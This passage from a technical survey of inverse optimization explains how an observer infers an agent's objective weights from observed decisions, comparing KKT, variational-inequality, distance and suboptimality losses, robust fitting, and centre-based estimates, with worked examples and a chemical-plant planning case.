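stationarity residual: Σ θⱼ∇φⱼ(x̂ₖ) − Σ λₖᵢ∇gᵢ(x̂ₖ)

complementarity residual: λₖᵢgᵢ(x̂ₖ) for each limit i

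The method minimizes a convex penalty on the residuals, such as the sum of their squares, by choosing one set of weights for all observations and a separate set of shadow prices for each. When only the objective is unknown, the residuals are linear in the weights and shadow prices, so the problem is convex.

In the shopping example with logarithms, suppose the observer tries weights of 0.5 and 0.5. At (8,2), the marginal gains are 0.0625 for the first good and 0.25 for the second, but both should equal the shadow price of the budget. The best compromise is a shadow price of 0.156, which leaves a residual of 0.094 for each good. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 bring both residuals to zero.

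To exclude all-zero weights, Keshavarz and colleagues recommend fixing a part of the objective that the observer already knows. In their main example, a consumer maximizes utility minus the amount paid, so the amount paid sets the scale, as the cost of effort did for the agent with four hours. If the smallest achievable residuals are large, they conclude that the assumed forward problem is a poor model of the agent.

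They tested this on a simulated consumer who buys five products. They drew 200 sets of prices between 8 and 12 and computed what the consumer would buy at each. The true utility was a sum of square roots, but they fitted a quadratic function. The predicted purchases were off by 5.4% on the data used for fitting and by 6% on new data. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the observer has assumed the right form. They also required the fitted quadratic to be non-decreasing only up to the largest purchases in the data. Beyond those it can decrease, which would wrongly imply that the consumer dislikes having more of a product.

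In a second experiment, the agent was a controller for a simulated system with ten state variables. It planned several steps ahead at every moment, which took a lot of computation. Keshavarz and colleagues gave their method the cost of each step and 100 observed actions, and used it to infer a quadratic function for the cost of all later steps. A simple controller that used this function and looked only one step ahead had an average cost of 173.4 over 1,000 steps, compared with 173.0 for the original. The quadratic function was a useful summary of the planner's behaviour, although nothing in the planner's program corresponded to it.

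Control engineers still use the approach. For example, *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes a version that turns the stationarity condition into a regression problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that the residuals are hard to interpret. A residual of 0.094 is a mismatch between marginal gains and does not directly measure how much the agent lost by its choice.

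### Variational inequalities

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*, start from a different test of optimality. If u is concave and the feasible set X is convex, x̂ is optimal exactly when

∇u(x̂)·(x − x̂) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

A decision x̂ passes the test if ∇u(x̂)·(x − x̂) ≤ 0 for every option x in X. This condition is a variational inequality, and it means that the slope of u at x̂ is not positive in the direction of any other option. If a decision fails the test, its error is the smallest ε for which ∇u(x̂)·(x − x̂) ≤ ε for every x in X.

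Suppose the agent with logarithmic objective terms and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 buys (7,3) instead of (8,2). Its marginal gains are then 0.114 for the first good and 0.067 for the second. Here ε is 0.143, the amount the agent would gain by moving all three units of spending from the second good to the first if these rates stayed constant. Because the rates change as spending moves, the most the agent could actually have gained is 0.026, by moving to (8,2), and this is the suboptimality loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that ε is never smaller than the suboptimality loss. The two are equal for linear objectives, whose rates stay constant.

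If the limits are linear and the rates are held constant at their values at x̂, finding the best option is a linear problem, so shadow prices again give a ceiling on what the agent could achieve. At (7,3) the lowest possible ceiling is 1.143 and the agent's choice is worth 1, which gives the same gap of 0.143. The inverse problem is to choose weights and shadow prices that make these gaps small across all observations. If the objective is linear in the weights and the limits are linear, minimizing the sum of the gaps or the largest gap is a linear program.

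Variational inequalities can also describe several agents whose best choices depend on one another. Traffic is in equilibrium when no driver could save time by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs. Bertsimas and colleagues can therefore infer costs from traffic as a whole, even if no single objective explains it.

They also prove a bound on the error for new decisions. Suppose the N observations are independent draws from one distribution, the feasible sets are bounded, and ε can never exceed B. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

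average ε on new decisions ≤ average ε on the observed decisions + [4B + 2√(2B ln(2/β))] / √N.

The last term shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many observations. With B = 1 and 95% confidence, the term is 0.94 for 100 observations, which is almost useless because ε can't exceed 1, and 0.094 for 10,000. In the experiments, the method did better than the theory guaranteed. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves a bound that shrinks faster, as 1/N, for a different kind of error in problems with whole-number decisions. This bound applies when, for every observation, the fitted weights give a unique best option and that option is at least as good as the agent's action on every feature.

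The bound of Bertsimas and colleagues applies to predictions, not weights. If the average ε is low on the observed decisions, it will probably be low on new ones from the same distribution. The shopping agent's weights could still be 0.8 or 0.667, and the bound does not cover prices outside that distribution. Bertsimas and colleagues accept this limit. They treat the observed system as a black box and want a model that predicts it well, whether or not the model describes how the system works. The bound also does not establish whether the estimated weights approach the true ones as noisy data accumulate. *Imputing a variational inequality function or a convex objective function* (Bayen and Thai, 2018) shows that earlier methods based on convex optimization are not robust to measurement errors and need complete observations.

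### Objectives of unknown form

An observer who does not know whether to assume logarithms or square roots can let the data determine more of the shape. Bertsimas and colleagues do this with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two decisions are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−c‖x − y‖²), which is 1 when the decisions are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each marginal gain is then a weighted sum of similarities to the N observed decisions:

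marginal gain from part i of the decision at x = Σ αᵢⱼ k(x̂ⱼ, x), summed over the observations j.

Many such functions fit the data, so the method picks the smoothest one that keeps the errors small, which amounts to a prior in favour of smooth objectives. There are infinitely many possible shapes, but Bertsimas and colleagues prove that one of the best solutions is always a sum with one term per observation. The observer therefore only has to solve a convex quadratic problem whose size grows with the number of observations.

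This flexibility makes the result harder to interpret, because the observer gets a long list of coefficients instead of a few meaningful weights. The method also fits each marginal gain separately, so together the gains may not be the gradient of any single objective. Computation can also be demanding. In *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization*, Long, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues (2024) found that a standard solver needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for 20,000 observations with their own kernel method. They developed an algorithm that updates only some of the unknowns at a time, and used it to imitate experts on simulated robot control tasks.

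Bertsimas and colleagues used kernels to test how much a unique answer depends on the assumed formula. They simulated two competing firms, each setting its price to maximize its revenue given the other's price, and recorded 250 noiseless pairs of prices. When they assumed the correct formula for demand, their method recovered each firm's marginal revenue function exactly, and the solution was unique. When they used a Gaussian kernel instead, they found a different function that also fit all 250 observations exactly. They then computed upper and lower limits for all the kernel functions that fit, and found a wide band around the true function.

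They argue that this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data of this kind. An observer can infer from a firm's choice that its marginal revenue is balanced at the price it chose, but can infer nothing about marginal revenue at prices far from it. An observer who had tried only the correct formula might have made confident claims about the slope of the function that the data alone would not have supported.

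The band was much narrower in their traffic experiment. They simulated 40 traffic patterns on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 links, and added random errors of up to 10% to the demand and the flows. The method had to estimate how travel time rises with congestion, which followed a fourth-degree polynomial in the simulation. They tuned the method on half of the patterns and fitted a third-degree polynomial to the other half. On 500 new patterns, the predicted flows were off by 5.5% on average, and ε averaged 6.5% of the lowest possible travel cost. The band was probably narrow partly because all the links shared one congestion function, so each pattern showed it at many levels of traffic, and partly because the method searched only among low-degree polynomials.

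## Fitting objectives to noisy and suboptimal decisions

No linear objective except zero makes the choice (2, 1.5) from option set A optimal. This mismatch has three possible explanations. The record may be wrong, for example because the agent chose (3, 1) but the timer failed. The agent may have fallen short of its own optimum because it got tired or overlooked a better option. Or the observer may have assumed the wrong kind of objective, since (2, 1.5) could be optimal for an agent whose objective has logarithmic terms and a penalty for effort.

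The observer can't tell from the record alone which of these happened, but the right next step depends on it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict the agent should filter out measurement errors but not the agent's mistakes, since the agent will probably keep making them. An assistant that works for the agent should filter out both, because its job is to pursue the agent's aims.

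### Three measures of misfit

An observer who can't get an exact fit can look for the weights with the smallest average misfit. One measure of misfit is the distance loss, the distance from the observed decision x̂ to the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate weights:

distance loss = min ‖x̂ − x‖, over all x that are optimal under θ.

The absolute suboptimality loss is how much better the agent could have done, as measured by the candidate weights:

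absolute suboptimality loss = max θ·x − θ·x̂, with the maximum over all x in X.

The relative suboptimality loss divides this amount by the best achievable value, max θ·x. For the choice (2, 1.5), the three losses are as follows.

| Candidate w | Absolute suboptimality | Relative suboptimality | Distance (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 31% | 1.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.354 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 23% | 1.118 |
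| 0.9 | 0.85 | 30% | 1.118 |

If w is 0.5 or more, the best option is (3,1), which is worth 1 + 2w. The agent's choice is worth 1.5 + 0.5w, so the absolute loss is 1.5w − 0.5. If w is below 0.5, the best option is (1,3) and the loss is 1.5 − 2.5w. The loss therefore forms a V, with a minimum of 0.25 at w = 0.5. Such a curve is easy to minimize, and Chan and colleagues show that for linear forward problems, minimizing the average absolute loss is a linear program. But the absolute loss depends on the scale of the weights, so the observer must again normalize them. As with the variational-inequality loss, a small absolute loss on the observed decisions implies bounds for new decisions but not for the weights.

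The relative loss does not change with the scale of the weights, which is useful when some decisions involve much larger amounts than others. But it depends on where the observer sets the zero point. If every option in A were worth an extra 2 to the agent, its choices and the absolute loss would stay the same, while the relative loss at w = 0.5 would halve to 6.25%. Minimizing a ratio is generally hard, but if the objective is linear and the best value is positive, the observer can rescale the weights so that the best value is 1, which removes the division. Chan and colleagues note that this loss has no statistical guarantees.

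The distance loss is in the units of the decision, here hours, so an observer can interpret it without knowing how much the agent values anything. However, it is much harder to minimize. For (2, 1.5), the loss is 1.118 for every w above 0.5, 0.354 at exactly 0.5, where the whole edge from (1,3) to (3,1) is optimal, and 1.803 below 0.5. If a program starts at w = 0.7 and makes small changes in either direction, the loss does not improve. The distance loss does have the strongest guarantee of the three: under certain conditions, the weights that minimize it approach the true ones as data accumulate.

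A small suboptimality loss does not always mean a small distance. Under w = 0.51, the choice (1,3) is worth only 0.04 less than the best option, (3,1), but it is 2.83 hours away from it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that curvature limits this discrepancy. If γ is the smallest curvature of the objective in any direction, then

suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × (distance loss)².

If the objective is strongly curved, an observer can therefore minimize the suboptimality loss, which is easier, and still get an upper bound on the distance. For a linear objective, γ is zero, so the inequality gives no upper bound.

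### Noise that looks like indifference

All three losses are lowest at w = 0.5, so an observer using any of them would conclude that the agent is indifferent between the goals. An indifferent agent loses little by dividing its hours poorly, so indifference can account for almost any error.

More records of the same kind do not help. Suppose the agent's true w is 0.7, so it aims for (3,1), but it falls short by an average of a hours on goal 1 and b hours on goal 2. For any w from 0.5 to 1, the average absolute loss is wa + (1 − w)b. The loss is lowest at w = 0.5 if a is larger than b, and at w = 1 if b is larger. The estimate therefore goes to one end of the range, and the true value of 0.7 does not affect which end. The distance loss has a similar problem. The edge that is optimal under w = 0.5 includes the corner (3,1), so no record can be further from the edge than from the corner, and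 w = 0.5 always fits at least as well as 0.7.

This bias does little harm if the observer only wants a rough description of past behaviour. It matters when someone acts on the estimate, because an assistant that treats the goals as equally valuable may spend most of the hours on the wrong one. It also misleads an observer who wants to know how strongly an AI system prefers one outcome to another, because a system that has a strong preference but acts on it poorly would appear to have none.

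The bias weakens if the agent's situation changes. Suppose that on some days an hour on goal 2 uses up only 0.8 hours of the agent's four. An agent with w = 0.5 would no longer be indifferent and would choose (1.6, 3), while an agent with w = 0.7 would choose (3, 1.25). An observer can tell the two apart even from noisy records of such days. Other remedies change the loss. Chan and colleagues report that Gupta and Zhang measure the distance only to optimal corners. For (2, 1.5) that distance is 1.118 for every w from 0.5 to 1, so the observer recovers the whole range of w that fits (3, 1). This loss makes sense if the agent was aiming for a corner. The augmented suboptimality loss instead favours objectives under which the observed decision beats distant alternatives by a margin.

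### When more data lead to the true objective

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as data accumulate. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) prove that minimizing the average squared distance loss is consistent for convex forward problems under some conditions. The feasible set must be bounded and have an interior. The errors must average zero and be independent of both the agent's situation and the decision it was aiming for. Any wrong weights must predict a different decision from the true weights in some situations that actually arise. Candidate weights may predict ties only in situations that have probability zero. Option set A on its own fails this last condition because w = 0.5 always predicts a tie there.

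Aswani and colleagues also consider an observer who has assumed the wrong form of objective, so no true weights exist. They prove that for objectives with curvature everywhere, the fitted weights' predictions still approach the best that the assumed form allows. For linear and other objectives that allow ties, they prove a weaker result, in which the predictions include decisions that are only nearly optimal.

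The drawback of the distance loss is the amount of computation it requires. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing it is NP-hard, even when the agent's own problem is a simple quadratic one. They show that a fast method for minimizing it would also solve a problem known to be hard, finding the best approximation to a three-dimensional array of numbers by products of three lists. For up to about five weights, they recommend solving a convex problem at each point on a fine grid of candidate weights. To smooth out the jumps in the loss, they count any decision within a small margin of the optimum as optimal. With 20 values per weight, the grid has 3.2 million points for five weights and about ten trillion for ten.

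A second method handles larger problems. It first averages the decisions the agent made in similar situations, so that the errors mostly cancel, and then finds the weights that minimize the suboptimality of these averages. Finding the weights is a convex problem if the objective is linear in them. This method is also consistent, but it needs a curved objective and usually more data. In a simulation with 100 weights and 1,000 records, its estimate was 2.7 away from the true weights, compared with 8.2 for the variational-inequality method of Bertsimas and colleagues and 17.8 for the KKT method of Keshavarz and colleagues.

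Aswani and colleagues prove with a small example that the variational-inequality and KKT methods are not consistent. An agent chooses a number x between 0 and 10 to minimize x² − (θ + u)x. The observer knows u, which is either 0 or 20 with equal probability, and wants to estimate θ, whose true value is 10. The agent chooses 5 when u is 0. When u is 20, the agent would choose 15 without the limit, so it chooses 10. The observer's record of each choice is either one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability. With unlimited data, the distance loss gives the correct value of 10, the variational-inequality method gives 9.84, and the KKT method gives 6.59. The average absolute suboptimality loss also gives the wrong answer here, since it is lowest at θ = 8.

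The limit causes the error. When u is 20, the agent would gain a lot from every further unit, so an agent with a record of 9 seems to have given up a large gain. A lower θ makes that gain look smaller. Without the limit, records that were too high would balance those that were too low. But the agent could not have chosen 11, and none of these losses treats a record of 11 as equal and opposite to a record of 9. The distance loss avoids the problem because it measures errors in the decision, where the noise enters.

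Linear problems should be affected most, since their optimal decisions almost always lie at a limit, and the simulations support this. With 1,000 records of a linear problem, the average error in θ was 0.0009 for the distance loss, 0.48 for the variational-inequality method and 0.82 for the KKT method. The true θ was the highest value the search allowed, which made the task easier, but the distance loss also recovered θ well when Aswani and colleagues drew it at random. In a quadratic problem, where more of the optimal decisions lay away from the limits, the errors were 0.006, 0.30 and 0.02 respectively.

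Consistency does not guarantee better predictions from small samples. When Aswani and colleagues deliberately fitted an objective with the wrong curvature to ten records, the KKT method predicted new decisions slightly better than the distance loss did. With 1,000 records, the KKT method's avoidable prediction error was almost eight times that of the distance loss.

They also tested the methods on real data from a thermostat in a university building in Berkeley. They assumed that the occupants were balancing comfort, which depends on the outdoor temperature, against the energy used for cooling. With two weights fitted to 1,000 settings, the distance loss predicted other settings with a typical error of 1.1°F, compared with 1.5°F for each of the earlier methods. Even when fitted to ten settings, it predicted better than the earlier methods did with 1,000. This is good evidence that the method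 predicts well, but the test can't show whether it recovered the occupants' true weights, because nobody knows them.

### An agent known to fall short

Sometimes the observer knows roughly how good the agent is at pursuing its objective. A planning program may stop as soon as it can prove that its plan is within 1% of the best, for example. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define a bounded rationality loss for an agent that accepts any decision within δ of the optimum:

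bounded rationality loss = max(absolute suboptimality loss − δ, 0).

Decisions within the tolerance count as a perfect fit. If the agent that chose (2, 1.5) has a tolerance of 0.5, every w from 0.4 to 0.67 fits perfectly, but with a tolerance of 0.25, only w = 0.5 does. When the observer knows that an agent is less competent, a wider range of objectives could explain its decision. This range reflects the observer's uncertainty better than a precise estimate of indifference would. The tolerance is in the same units as the objective, so it can be interpreted only once the observer has fixed the scale of the weights.

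If δ is unknown, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest finding the smallest δ for which some weights explain every observed decision. This is a convex problem when the objective is linear in the weights. But choosing the smallest δ makes the agent look as competent as the data allow. For (2, 1.5), it gives δ = 0.25 and w = 0.5, the same indifferent agent as before. If the records are inaccurate or the observer has the wrong form of objective, δ also includes those errors as well as the agent's suboptimality.

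The loss treats all decisions within the tolerance alike, whereas the Boltzmann model common in inverse reinforcement learning makes worse decisions less likely.

In simulations, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues gave an agent a tolerance of 1 and tried to predict its imperfect decisions from ten records. In problems with ten decision variables and ten limits that varied between records, their method had an average loss of 0.025 on new decisions, compared with 0.043 for the variational-inequality method. However, its predictions were usually no closer to the real decisions, and in most of the larger problems they were slightly further away. Their method also included protection against unrepresentative data, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from knowing the tolerance, δ.

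### Robust fitting and outliers

Distributionally robust optimization provides that protection. Ten records are a small sample of an agent's behaviour, and the weights that fit them best may fit the next ten badly. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider every distribution of decisions within a certain distance of the observed records, and choose the weights with the smallest worst-case average loss across these distributions. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift that turns one distribution into the other. A limit of 0.1 allows all ten records to shift by 0.1, or one record to shift by 1.

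Suppose the only record is (3,1), which every w from 0.5 to 1 explains, and the budget is 0.1 hours. If the observer adds up the shifts on both goals, the worst case is that the agent spent 0.1 hours less on goal 1 than recorded. The loss is then 0.1w, which is smallest at w = 0.5, so robust fitting also selects the indifferent agent. If the observer instead measures a shift by the larger of its two parts, both entries can fall by 0.1. The worst loss is then 0.1 for every w in the range, so robust fitting does not narrow it. The way the observer measures shifts can therefore work like a regularizer.

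The method's guarantee requires the observer to know a limit on the distance between the distribution of noisy records and that of the agent's true decisions. If the budget covers this limit plus an allowance for the small sample, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, the average loss on new, noise-free decisions is no higher than the worst case the method computed.

The allowance shrinks very slowly in large problems. If ten numbers describe each situation and ten more describe each decision, halving the allowance takes about a million times as many records. In practice, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues choose the budget by cross-validation, fitting the weights to some records and testing them on the rest. A budget chosen this way may be too small for the guarantee to apply.

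In simulations, robust fitting still did better than the variational-inequality method. With ten noisy records of a linear problem with ten variables and ten limits, it reduced the average suboptimality on new decisions from 0.14 to 0.12. With 50 of each, the reduction was from 0.62 to 0.54. For linear objectives, the variational-inequality method minimizes the ordinary suboptimality loss, so the gain came from the robustness. Robust fitting also predicted decisions more closely than a program that minimized the distance loss directly. That program failed to find any solution within its limit of 2,000 steps once there were more than ten records. For small samples, robustness may therefore matter more than using the theoretically correct loss. For quadratic objectives, however, even computing the worst case for given weights is NP-hard, so robust fitting has to use an approximation that overestimates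 it.

Outliers require a different approach. Suppose nine records show (3,1) and the tenth shows (1,3) because somebody entered the hours in the wrong columns. Only w = 0.5 makes all ten choices optimal, so minimizing the average loss returns 0.5. One bad record has changed the estimate from a preference for goal 1 to indifference, and because the loss is zero, the observer has no reason to suspect an error.

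Quantile fitting ignores the worst part of the data. The observer minimizes the loss that a chosen share of the records, say 90%, do not exceed, rather than the average loss. In this example the bad record drops out, and every w from 0.5 to 1 fits again. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues warn that using a quantile can increase the number of objectives that fit, since an objective then has to explain only some of the data. The calculation can also be hard, because the observer has to choose which records to ignore, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten out of 100. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues mostly work with the average of the worst losses instead, which is easier to compute but gives outliers more influence than the ordinary average does.

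Ignoring outliers is reasonable if they come from recording errors, but riskier when the observer wants to know what an AI system is pursuing. If the system behaves differently in 5% of situations, that behaviour might reflect a part of its objective that the other 95% do not involve, and using a 90% quantile would discard those records.

### Errors that do not average out

The consistency theorem of Aswani and colleagues requires errors that average to zero. Random errors in opposite directions cancel as the records accumulate, leaving the agent's intended decision. An error that always goes in the same direction does not cancel, so the result is the intended decision plus that error.

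If the agent minimizes x² − (θ + u)x with θ = 10, and u is always small enough for the upper limit not to matter, it should choose (10 + u)/2. If every record is one unit too low, the observer sees (8 + u)/2, and θ = 8 explains all the records perfectly. More data only make the observer more confident of the wrong value. Tests on new records do not reveal the error, because θ = 8 predicts those perfectly too. The result is the same if the records are accurate but the agent always chooses one unit less than its optimum.

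The guarantee for robust fitting requires only a known limit on the size of the errors, which need not average zero. If the observer knows that no record is off by more than one unit, the budget can include errors of that size, and the ceiling on the loss still holds. But the ceiling only limits how badly the weights explain the agent's true decisions, and the weights can still be wrong. The bounded rationality loss has a similar limitation, because it allows for mistakes of a certain size without using the fact that they all go the same way. To correct a consistent bias, the observer needs information about the bias from outside the records.

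### Production plans at a chemical company

Most of these experiments used simulated agents, but *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on expert planners at a Dow Chemical Company plant. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order on one production unit, and the planners decide how much of each to make before switching to the next. An interview with a planner produced a list of seven things that might matter: the cost of holding inventory, having too little or too much of a product at the start or end of its production run (four separate terms), production cycles of irregular length, and gaps in production.

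Dixit and colleagues had 70 plans, each covering 200 time periods. They fitted the seven weights to 50 of the plans and tested the predictions on the other 20, repeating this for five random splits. They minimized the absolute suboptimality loss, with a penalty that favours weights of zero. The distance loss would have required computing a complete predicted plan for every record, with all its yes-or-no decisions, during the search for the weights. Even with the suboptimality loss, fitting took most of an hour for the seven-weight model and nearly 17 hours for a version whose weights varied by product and over time.

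The weight on holding inventory came out as zero, although this was the only one of the seven terms that the company could readily express in money. A model that used only the holding cost predicted much lower inventories than the planners kept, and the model with all seven terms predicted best. Dixit and colleagues then derived eleven hypotheses from their results, and an expert planner confirmed nine of them. For example, the planner agreed that planners never calculate holding costs when they make decisions, and that they consider a shortage worse than a surplus.

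The expert rejected two hypotheses. The weights implied that planners care more about inventory at the end of a production run than at the start, but the expert said that if anything the opposite was true. When Dixit and colleagues let the weights differ between four parts of the planning period, the order reversed. The mistake seems to have come from the form of the original objective, which kept priorities constant over time.

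The other rejected hypothesis was that planners carefully weigh gaps in production against inventory levels. The expert said that they hardly ever leave the plant idle on purpose, so the weight on gaps should have been much higher. But the plans contained a few short gaps, and nobody knows why. A high weight would have made those plans look very bad, so the method produced a lower one. This resembles the bias towards indifference in option set A, because a few unexplained deviations made the planners seem to care less about gaps than they did.

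The score of nine out of eleven probably overstates how well the method recovered the planners' objectives. A single expert judged the hypotheses, and some of them, such as a strong desire to avoid downtime, would likely be true at almost any plant. One of the nine was the expert's own correction of the claim about production runs. The expert also confirmed that planners pay more attention to some products than to others, but Dixit and colleagues did not learn whether the model had picked the right products. They caution that a high weight on avoiding shortages of a product may not mean that the product is important. The weight may instead reflect company forecasts that repeatedly underestimate demand for it.

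## Choosing among objectives that fit, and narrowing them with more observations

When the agent chooses (3,1) from option set A, every w from 0.5 to 1 explains the choice perfectly, so no measure of misfit can narrow the range. The observer can pick one value by some rule, report the whole range, or watch the agent choose from other options.

### The circumcenter and the incenter

The simplest rule is to take whatever weights the solver returns. Solvers for linear programs often stop at a corner of the inverse-feasible set, where the observed decision ties with others. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, an agent picks two numbers between −1 and 1. It always wants the first to be as large as possible. It wants the second to be large when a signal is on and small when the signal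 is off, so it chooses (1,1) or (1,−1). An objective that values only the first number makes all these choices optimal, and more data of the same kind will never contradict it. But this objective is indifferent to the second number, so an assistant that used it would have to guess that number every time.

Other rules use a direction in the middle of the set. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel proposed the circumcenter, the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any objective in the set. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) proposed the incenter, the direction in the set with the largest angle to its boundary. With only two weights, the two centres are the same because both bisect the wedge of possible objectives. The wedge for (3,1) runs from 0° to 45°, so both centres lie at 22.5°, which corresponds to w = 0.707.

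With three weights they can differ. Suppose the agent has six hours for three goals, and can spend at most three hours on goal 1 and at most five on goals 1 and 2 together. It chooses (3,2,1). The normals of the three binding limits imply only that θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ θ₃ ≥ 0.

| Estimate | Weights on goals 1, 2 and 3 | Largest possible angle to the true objective | Angle to the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
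| A corner of the set | 1, 0, 0 | 54.7° | 0° |
| Circumcenter | 0.577, 0.239, 0.184 | 27.6° | 3.5° |
| Incenter | 0.529, 0.333, 0.138 | 34.3° | 12.5° |

The angle to the true objective limits the regret. If the true weight vector has length 1 and any two options are at most one unit apart, an adversary who chooses the options can make the regret as large as the sine of this angle. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.46 for the circumcenter, 0.56 for the incenter and 0.82 for the corner. However, the circumcenter lies close to the boundary where goals 2 and 3 count equally. Each boundary comes from comparing the observed decision with an alternative, so an error in the data can shift it. A shift of 4° could leave the circumcenter outside the set, while the incenter could remain inside after a shift of 12°.

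The incenter is also much easier to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the objective in the set that is farthest from a given candidate is NP-hard in general. The observer has the set as a list of inequalities, and a short list can describe a shape with exponentially many corners, any of which might be the farthest. Finding the distance to the boundary takes only one calculation per inequality. If the set has an interior, the observer can find the incenter by solving a convex problem:

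minimize ‖θ‖ subject to θ·(φ(x̂) − φ(x)) ≥ ‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖ for every option x.

The observed decision has to score higher than each alternative by at least the distance between them. For the choice (3,1) in option set A, comparing it with the corner (3,0) gives θ₂ ≥ 1, and comparing it with the corner (1,3) gives θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ √2. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (2.414, 1), which again gives w = 0.707.

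Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing from the set, using a simulated agent that makes six yes-or-no choices under four limits. They drew ten sets of true weights, fitted each method to 100 decisions and tested it on 100 new ones. They conclude that the incenter may predict better than the circumcenter in practice, and suggest that robustness to errors in the data may matter more than robustness to the worst possible true weights. But the simulated decisions contained no errors, so this experiment can't confirm their explanation.

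### Margins for inconsistent choices

If no objective fits all the data, the inverse-feasible set is empty and has no centre. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues extend the incenter to this case by allowing observed decisions to miss their margins at a cost. The cost is the augmented suboptimality loss:

augmented suboptimality loss = max [θ·φ(x) − θ·φ(x̂) + ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖], over all x in X.

Without the last term, this is the absolute suboptimality loss. The observer minimizes the average loss plus a small multiple of ‖θ‖².

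The added distance penalizes the zero objective. For the choice (3,1), all-zero weights have an ordinary suboptimality loss of zero but an augmented loss of 3.6, which is the distance to the farthest option, (0,3).

The augmented loss also penalizes ties, which makes the method less sensitive to outliers. In the earlier example of nine records of (3,1) and one mistaken record of (1,3), the ordinary loss selects a tie at w = 0.5. Under the augmented loss, each record in a tie misses its margin by 2.83, the distance between the two choices. The observer does better by giving the nine correct records their full margin and accepting a loss of 5.66 on the tenth, which reduces the average loss from 2.83 to 0.57. The estimate is then w = 0.707, the same as it would be without the mistaken record.

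The estimate depends on how the observer measures distance. If the observer uses the total number of hours by which two options differ, instead of the straight-line distance, the incenter for (3,1) moves from 0.707 to 0.75. The agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either measure.

Machine learning researchers had already arrived at similar formulas. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that in special cases their method is the same as an earlier method for learning to plan from examples, and as a structured support vector machine, a classifier whose possible answers are complex objects such as routes.

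In large problems the observer cannot list every option, so the algorithm picks one record at random and looks for the option that violates the margin most. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the observed decision and away from those of that option. The search can be approximate, which helps when the forward problem is hard. If the option it finds is within ε of the worst, the algorithm's guarantee weakens by the average ε.

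### Reporting the whole set

A central estimate leaves out the observer's uncertainty. After the choice (3,1), the range from 0.5 to 1 is a more complete answer than 0.707, and an assistant can use it directly. On days when an hour on goal 2 uses only 0.8 hours of the agent's four, the best choice is (1.6, 3) if w is below 0.556 and (3, 1.25) if w is above that. Picking (3, 1.25) leads to a regret of at most 0.175, at w = 0.5, while picking (1.6, 3) can lead to a regret of 1.4, at w = 1. The estimate of 0.707 also leads to (3, 1.25), but it doesn't show that this choice could be wrong or how small the regret would be. If even the safer option could lead to large regret, the assistant would have a reason to ask the agent before acting.

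With many weights, the set is hard to describe, but the observer can still answer specific questions about it. If all weights are non-negative and sum to 1, one linear program finds the largest difference between option y's score and option z's score (y minus z) under any objective in the set, and another finds the smallest. If the smallest difference is positive, y scores higher than z under every objective that fits the data.

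The set is only useful if noise has not already collapsed it. The corner-based loss of Gupta and Zhang helps to prevent this.

### A second option set

Suppose the same agent later faces option set B:

x₁ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6.

An hour on goal 1 now uses twice as much of the shared resource as an hour on goal 2. The agent chooses (1,4). The binding limits have normals (0,1) and (2,1), so θ must lie between those directions and w can be at most 0.667. Combined with the first choice, this narrows w to between 0.5 and 0.667, and the incenter moves from 0.707 to 0.581.

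In option set B, agents with w below 0.667 choose (1,4) and agents with w above 0.667 choose (3,0). That threshold lies inside the range of w that was still possible, so either choice would have ruled out some objectives. Option set A's threshold, w = 0.5, is on the edge of that range, so the observer would have learned nothing new about w by repeating it.

Repetition does help when the records are noisy. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* studies repeated observations of one decision whose errors average to zero. If σ is the typical error, 4σ²/ε² records bring the expected error in the estimated decision below ε. With errors of half an hour, 100 records reduce the expected error to about six minutes. The observer then knows that the agent chose (3,1), but still knows only that w is between 0.5 and 1. The result also requires the observer to keep records that look impossible, because when a linear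 problem has a unique optimum, errors around it can average to zero only if some records fall outside the feasible set. Discarding those records as mistakes, or using a form that won't accept them, pulls the average away from the true decision.

Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, point out that if the option set is curved, like an ellipsoid, a single optimal choice reveals the direction of the objective. Suppose the agent can choose any point with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 10. It chooses (3,1) only if its weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, so w is exactly 0.75. An observer who designs the test can sometimes offer such a set, but not when the options are whole units or yes-or-no choices.

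If the observer can't design the tests, varied situations may still arrive by chance. Fatemi and colleagues consider an agent that never makes mistakes and meets T situations drawn at random from one distribution. They choose weights that fit all T decisions, using a rule that gives a unique answer. With probability at least 1 − β, the share of new situations in which the agent's choice is not optimal under these weights is at most

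(2/T) × (d + ln(1/β)),

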